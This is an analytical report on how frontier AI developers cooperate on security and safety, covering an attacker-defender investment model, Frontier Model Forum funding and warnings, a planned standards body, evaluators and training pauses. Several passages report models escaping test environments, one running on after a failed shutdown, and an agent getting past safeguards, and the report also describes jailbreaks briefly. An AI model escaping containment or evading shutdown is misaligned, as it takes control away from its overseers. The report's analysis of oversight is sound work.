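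Anthropic intended Glasswing to give defenders a head start, but attackers can respond by investing in AI themselves. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this as a contest in which one defender invests x in AI and one attacker invests a. The probability of a breach has three parts.

1. The threat's strength is R = q₀·g(a). Here q₀ is the chance of a breach if neither side invests in AI, and g(a) starts at 1 and rises as the attacker invests.
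2. The defence's strength is h = (1 − q₀)·(1 + e(a)·x). Here e(a) is the effectiveness of each unit of defensive investment, which falls as the attacker learns to get around the defence.
3. The chance of a breach is R/(R + h), as in Tullock's lottery.

The attacker's investment therefore makes attacks stronger and the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is zero when the defender has no AI, so the defender's investment gives the attacker an additional reason to invest. The table shows an example with q₀ = 50%, g(a) = √(1+a) and e(a) = 2/(1+a), in which the attacker raises its investment from 0 to 1.

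| Defender's investment (x) | Chance of a breach, a = 0 | Chance of a breach, a = 1 | Attacker's gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 58.6% | 8.6 |
| 1 | 25.0% | 41.4% | 16.4 |
| 5 | 8.3% | 19.1% | 10.7 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 6.3% | 3.9 |

The first unit of defensive investment nearly doubles the attacker's return from AI. Much more investment makes the defence so strong that the return falls again. Defence is still worthwhile in this example, because each increase in x lowers the chance of a breach. But a defender that expects a = 0 and invests 1 will think it has cut the risk to 25%, when the risk would be 41% if the attacker responded with a = 1.

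Bono doubts that defenders can escape this problem by using AI to attack their own systems first, which is close to what Glasswing's partners do. Attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders have to fix each flaw they find without interrupting service or breaking other software. The slow pace of open-source repairs fits this argument, though the model doesn't include a patching stage.

The model also shows why defenders gain from sharing what they learn about attacks. Suppose a defender divides a fixed capacity to analyse signs of attack evenly among N systems. If a fraction c of what it learns about one system is useful for each of the others, every system benefits from (1 + c(N−1))/N of the total capacity. With ten systems, that share is 10% if nothing carries over, 55% if half does, and 100% if everything does.

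Bono extends this reasoning to many organisations, though without a formal model. Each organisation spends too much on private defence, partly because stronger defences send attackers to someone else. It also spends too little on shared detection, because most of the benefit goes to others. A fix to a common component protects all of its users, so it doesn't shift attacks from one to another.

Glasswing's first agreements included confidentiality terms that partners had requested. ITPro reports that Anthropic relaxed these terms in May so that partners could tell one another and outsiders about the threats they found. That should bring the coalition closer to the sharing that Bono recommends. But when attackers compromise a software supplier, the compromise passes to the supplier's customers automatically, and shared warnings can only help those customers catch what the attackers do next.

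## Joint standards, outside evaluators and pauses among frontier developers

Before Glasswing began, the largest AI developers were exchanging warnings about attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2026 several developers also promised to accept common safety checks, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work. It is much easier to find out who took part in these efforts than how much each company contributed.

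### Equal dues and a research fund

Member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, according to its *Our mission*. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, but its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) doesn't divide these totals by company, so outsiders cannot calculate each firm's share of the funding.

The Forum may charge its members a flat fee of $500,000 a year. Its first tax return, copied in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, shows $2 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024, with $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of that year. Four founding members paying $500,000 each would produce that total, and six members would produce the following year's $3 million. Unequal fees could also produce these totals.

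A flat membership fee prevents the pattern that theory predicts for voluntary gifts to a pooled fund, in which one large donor pays nearly everything, because a company that pays nothing can't be a member. But if every member is to stay, the fee can't be higher than the least interested one will accept. Suppose membership is worth $3 million a year to one firm, $1 million to a second and $0.5 million to a third. A flat fee that keeps all three raises at most $1.5 million, while fees in proportion to each firm's benefit could raise up to $4.5 million. Equal dues can therefore make a pooled fund work much like a weakest-link task, in which the lowest contribution determines the result.

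Dues don't seem to have limited the Forum's work at first, since it spent only $1.03 million of its $2 million that year. The accounts don't include the time that members' specialists spend in its working groups, which may be worth more than the fees.

The AI Safety Fund is a separate pool of $12 million for outside research. Its backers are the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the backers but not how much each gave.

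Amazon and Meta are not on the list of backers, but this is weak evidence of free riding because they joined the Forum after the fund began. They can still use much of what the fund pays for. For example, one grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test whether or not they paid into the fund.

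Theory predicts that one or two backers gave most of the money. A dated list of gifts would show whether they did, and would help show whether companies gave less when a foundation gave more, as we would expect if they care only about the size of the fund. A company that wants credit for its own gift has less reason to cut back.

### Warnings that only members receive

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to the models and dangerous abilities the models develop. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary and restricted to members. A typical warning might concern a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules.

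Other developers have a reason to join because only members receive the warnings, whereas anyone can read the fund's published research. But the restriction leaves those developers less protected, and a thief or terrorist can use their models instead of a member's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced a plan to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

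For any one attack, warnings are close to a best-shot contribution, because the first developer to notice can alert everyone. Suppose developer A has a 40% chance of noticing a new attack within a week, and B, which has fewer users and testers, has a 10% chance. If these chances are independent and the developers share what they find, both will know within a week 46% of the time. Sharing raises B's chance of knowing by 36 percentage points and A's by 6. A still has a good reason to share if a successful attack on B would also harm A, for example by letting a criminal use B's model against A's systems.

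Rivalry discourages developers from reporting weaknesses in their own models, because competitors may use the news to win customers. Theory therefore predicts that the developer with the best monitoring will supply most warnings about outside attackers, while every member will be slower to report its own failures. The Forum has announced that members shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and details of security weaknesses, but it hasn't published how much each member contributed. To test the prediction, researchers would need the number of warnings from each member, the share that were new to the others, and the time each recipient took to act.

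### A standards body with three founders

Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want a body with more power to check developers' work, which they plan to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. In July, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had suggested either a public-private partnership or self-regulation, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

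The body does not appear to have launched by early December, although news reports have sometimes treated it as if it already existed. In late September its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The membership rules were undecided in September, and the companies have not announced how they would divide its costs.

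The fullest account of the plan is 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, turn developers' voluntary promises into specific requirements and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should also test models itself. A US government centre already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted the centre had the resources to keep up.

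SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. But a federal agency supervises FINRA, and US law requires most brokers to belong to it, whereas a developer that dislikes SAFA's standards could leave or never join.

When membership is voluntary, the founders must choose between a strict standard and one that more developers will accept. Suppose five developers would accept at most 12, 10, 8, 4 and 1 weeks of outside testing before each release. If all five must agree, the standard is 1 week. If the first three form a separate body, they can agree on 8 weeks, but the other two do no outside testing.

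Which body is better depends on how the developers' efforts combine. If each developer's models add their own separate risk, total testing matters most, and the small body provides 24 weeks of testing compared with 5. If one untested model is enough to cause the disaster, one week of testing for every developer may be worth more than 8 weeks for three. SAFA looks closer to the small, strict body, because Meta and many developers of openly available models are not expected to be in its first round of assessments. A more capable model could bring any of them under its standards later.

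The table compares SAFA's founders with the participants in three other efforts. The Paris call for AI safety and security is a declaration by six governments and ten companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September.

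| Company | Forum member (2025) | SAFA founder | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column, but signing a declaration is weak evidence of effort. A company gives up nothing by signing if it already does what the declaration requires or if it ignores the declaration afterwards. To measure contributions, a researcher would have to compare each company's testing before and after it signed, and compare both with testing at companies that did not sign.

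Developers have also said little about who should do more. The Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III presented to technology executives on 4 December, come closest. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the principle that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A company's share could be proportionate to its revenue, the harm its products might cause, or its ability to prevent that harm, and could vary greatly depending on which measure is used.

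### Evaluators who stay inside the company

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to frontier developers to check their safety measures. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Permanent access for evaluators matters because some dangers arise before release. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. In one incident, an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might never learn of such a failure.

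Each evaluator mainly reduces the risk from one company's models. Depending on where the danger comes from, the public's protection is roughly either the sum of the evaluators' work across companies or only as strong as the work at the weakest company. Companies also compete for the same few specialists. If only 20 people can do this work and Anthropic and OpenAI take 8 each, 4 remain for everyone else. Counting only the dollars each company spends would miss this shortage, and the companies with the weakest safety teams might need those specialists more.

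Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. This would ease the shortage of skilled evaluators, since the developers employ many of them. But a rival has reasons to exaggerate flaws, delay the release and learn trade secrets. An independent evaluator has less to gain from doing so, though one that depends on the developer for its income may be reluctant to report flaws.

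*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls and have outside auditors assess the safety risks of their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers a board committee and that President Trump would name someone to oversee it.

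Layers of control inside one company can substitute for each other, because only one of them needs to catch a problem. If internal staff, an auditor and a board committee each miss half of all serious problems, and their mistakes are independent, only 12.5% get past all three. But if the auditor and the committee see only what the staff report to them, they can't catch anything the staff miss, and 50% still get through. An auditor with its own access to the models is therefore far more useful than one that reads the company's summaries.

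Safety checks at one company don't substitute for checks at another, since Google's auditor cannot catch a problem at xAI. Theory predicts that a voluntary accord with six very different signatories will require little more than the least willing of them would have done anyway. To see whether the accord had changed anything, researchers could compare each company's practice before and after it, including how many days auditors spent there, what access they had, what problems they found, and how often a finding delayed a release.

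Until such data exist, the AI Safety Index offers a rough comparison of what developers do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies from A to F. For the December 2025 edition, the experts used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI each a D.

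The index is a limited measure of contributions. Its evidence comes from public documents and a voluntary survey, so grades may be too low for companies that do good work in private and too high for those that write good policies but ignore them. The December 2025 edition also came before the incidents and promises of 2026. An overall grade lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, but excellent documentation cannot stop a thief from copying a badly protected model. For weakest-link tasks, each company's lowest grade would be more informative than its average.

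### The pauses of August and September

The pauses in 2026 covered different kinds of work. In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in training aimed at preparing its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in riskier kinds of training.

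OpenAI's September pause was wider. After another agent got around its safeguards, the company said it would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools until it had better protection, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. According to Fladgate, OpenAI also cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of the month.

These pauses can't be ranked by their length alone, because a week without any training sets a company back much more than a week without a few risky exercises. A company can also move its staff and chips to other work during a pause. A fair comparison would need figures for the computing power left idle, the delay to each product and the income lost, which neither company has published.

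Both companies also had private reasons to pause. They had found their own models escaping test environments, and another escape could bring lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. A pause that a company would have made anyway still helps the others, but it isn't evidence that the company gave something up for their sake.

The usual objection to one company pausing is that the fastest developer determines when a dangerous ability first appears. Suppose three developers would reach that ability in 12, 15 and 18 months if none of them paused.

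| Who pauses | Length of pause | When the ability first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Month 12 |
| The leader | 2 months | Month 14 |
| The leader | 6 months | Month 15 |
| The second developer | 6 months | Month 12 |
| All three | 6 months | Month 18 |

The leader can delay the danger alone, but only by the length of its lead. If it is three months ahead and pauses for six, the last three months achieve nothing because the second developer has overtaken it. A pause by the second developer achieves nothing until the leader also slows down. The two contributions are therefore complements, meaning that each achieves more when the other is also made, and the leader has to contribute first.

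The leader can also push its rivals to move faster. Each time it releases a better model, they may lose customers unless they shorten their own testing. In the race models described earlier, rivals slow down if one firm can credibly commit to going slower. Evaluators with permanent access could help make that commitment credible by confirming that training had stopped.

The counter-argument is that many dangers don't depend on a particular ability appearing for the first time. Each developer's current models can already cause harm, and a pause can make those models safer even if nobody else slows down. In the earlier example of two developers with independent risks of disaster, one could nearly halve the combined risk by removing its own.

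The two arguments therefore concern different dangers. The counter-argument is stronger for accidents during training and testing, which prompted the pauses of 2026. But if the danger is a new ability that anyone could misuse once it exists, a pause longer than the leading developer's head start works only if the others join.

To separate a pause's effect on the developer's own models from its effect on the race between developers, researchers would need each pausing developer's rate of serious incidents before and after the pause, and its rivals' training and release dates. If a pause works only through the developer's own models, the developer's incident rate should fall while its rivals' schedules stay the same. If the pause also eases the race, rivals should lengthen their tests or delay their releases. Two or three pauses are too few to settle this, and rivals plan many releases long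 before they learn of a pause.

### Do developers have enough reason to slow down alone?

Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. He also said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He therefore disputes only the need for developers to coordinate a slowdown, and his position is compatible with a company slowing down on its own.

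Whether he is right depends on how much of the harm a developer would bear itself. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $100 million and prevents expected harm of $300 million. If the developer would bear more than a third of that harm, it will delay without any agreement. If the harm would fall equally on five developers, one that delayed alone would lose $100 million to save itself $60 million.

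All five would nevertheless gain from delaying together. Each would pay $100 million and avoid $300 million of harm, $60 million from each of the five delays. But they would still ignore harm to the public unless a law or a court made them account for it.

Meta's delay fits both Zuckerberg's argument and the opposite view, because nobody outside the company knows how long it would have waited if it had considered everyone's losses. Changes in liability would provide better evidence. If developers tested their models for longer after a court or an insurer made them pay for more of the harm, their natural incentives had been too weak.

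### Safety agreements and competition law

Competition law limits what developers can agree to. If the main suppliers of a product agree to delay a better version, their customers have to wait for it and may pay more for the current one. Such an agreement can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary cartel, even when the companies are trying to prevent accidents.

Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

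Fixed costs make his concern plausible. If a new standard cost every coalition member $20 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion and 4% for one that earns $500 million. The large company could honestly describe the standard as a contribution to safety and still gain from it if its smaller rival had to leave the market. A standard could reduce this problem by exempting models below a certain level of ability, or by having large members pay for small members' tests.

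In defence of cooperation, Chris Lehane of OpenAI pointed to airlines, which compete for passengers but have worked together on safety for decades. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Lehane considered collective safety more important than first obtaining an exemption. The airline comparison fits shared warnings and technical standards well, but it fits a joint pause less well because developers would be agreeing to keep better products off the market.

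The Forum limits what its members exchange. Its agreement covers specific threats to public safety and national security, and its lawyers designed the process to comply with competition law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Neither the Forum's arrangement nor the proposed exemption would clearly cover an agreement about when to train or release a model.

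A company can also pause without asking its rivals to do the same, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. This carries much less legal risk, but the company can't be sure others will follow. Payments could give slower or less careful rivals a reason to follow, but paying a competitor to keep a product off the market is the sort of deal competition authorities look for.

Governments could avoid the problem by deciding themselves which models are too dangerous to release. According to The Business Times, Anthropic gave US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model that might kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers would then not need an agreement among themselves, and a company that rejected voluntary standards would still have to obey the law. Large developers might still lobby for rules that suit them, so Ferguson's concern would remain.

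Data on new companies could help show whether a common standard improves safety or protects established companies from competition. If it improves safety, serious incidents should become rarer while new developers keep entering the market. If it mainly protects established companies, fewer new developers will appear and prices will rise, with little change in the number of incidents. A standard could also do both, and regulators would then have to decide how much competition to give up for the extra safety.
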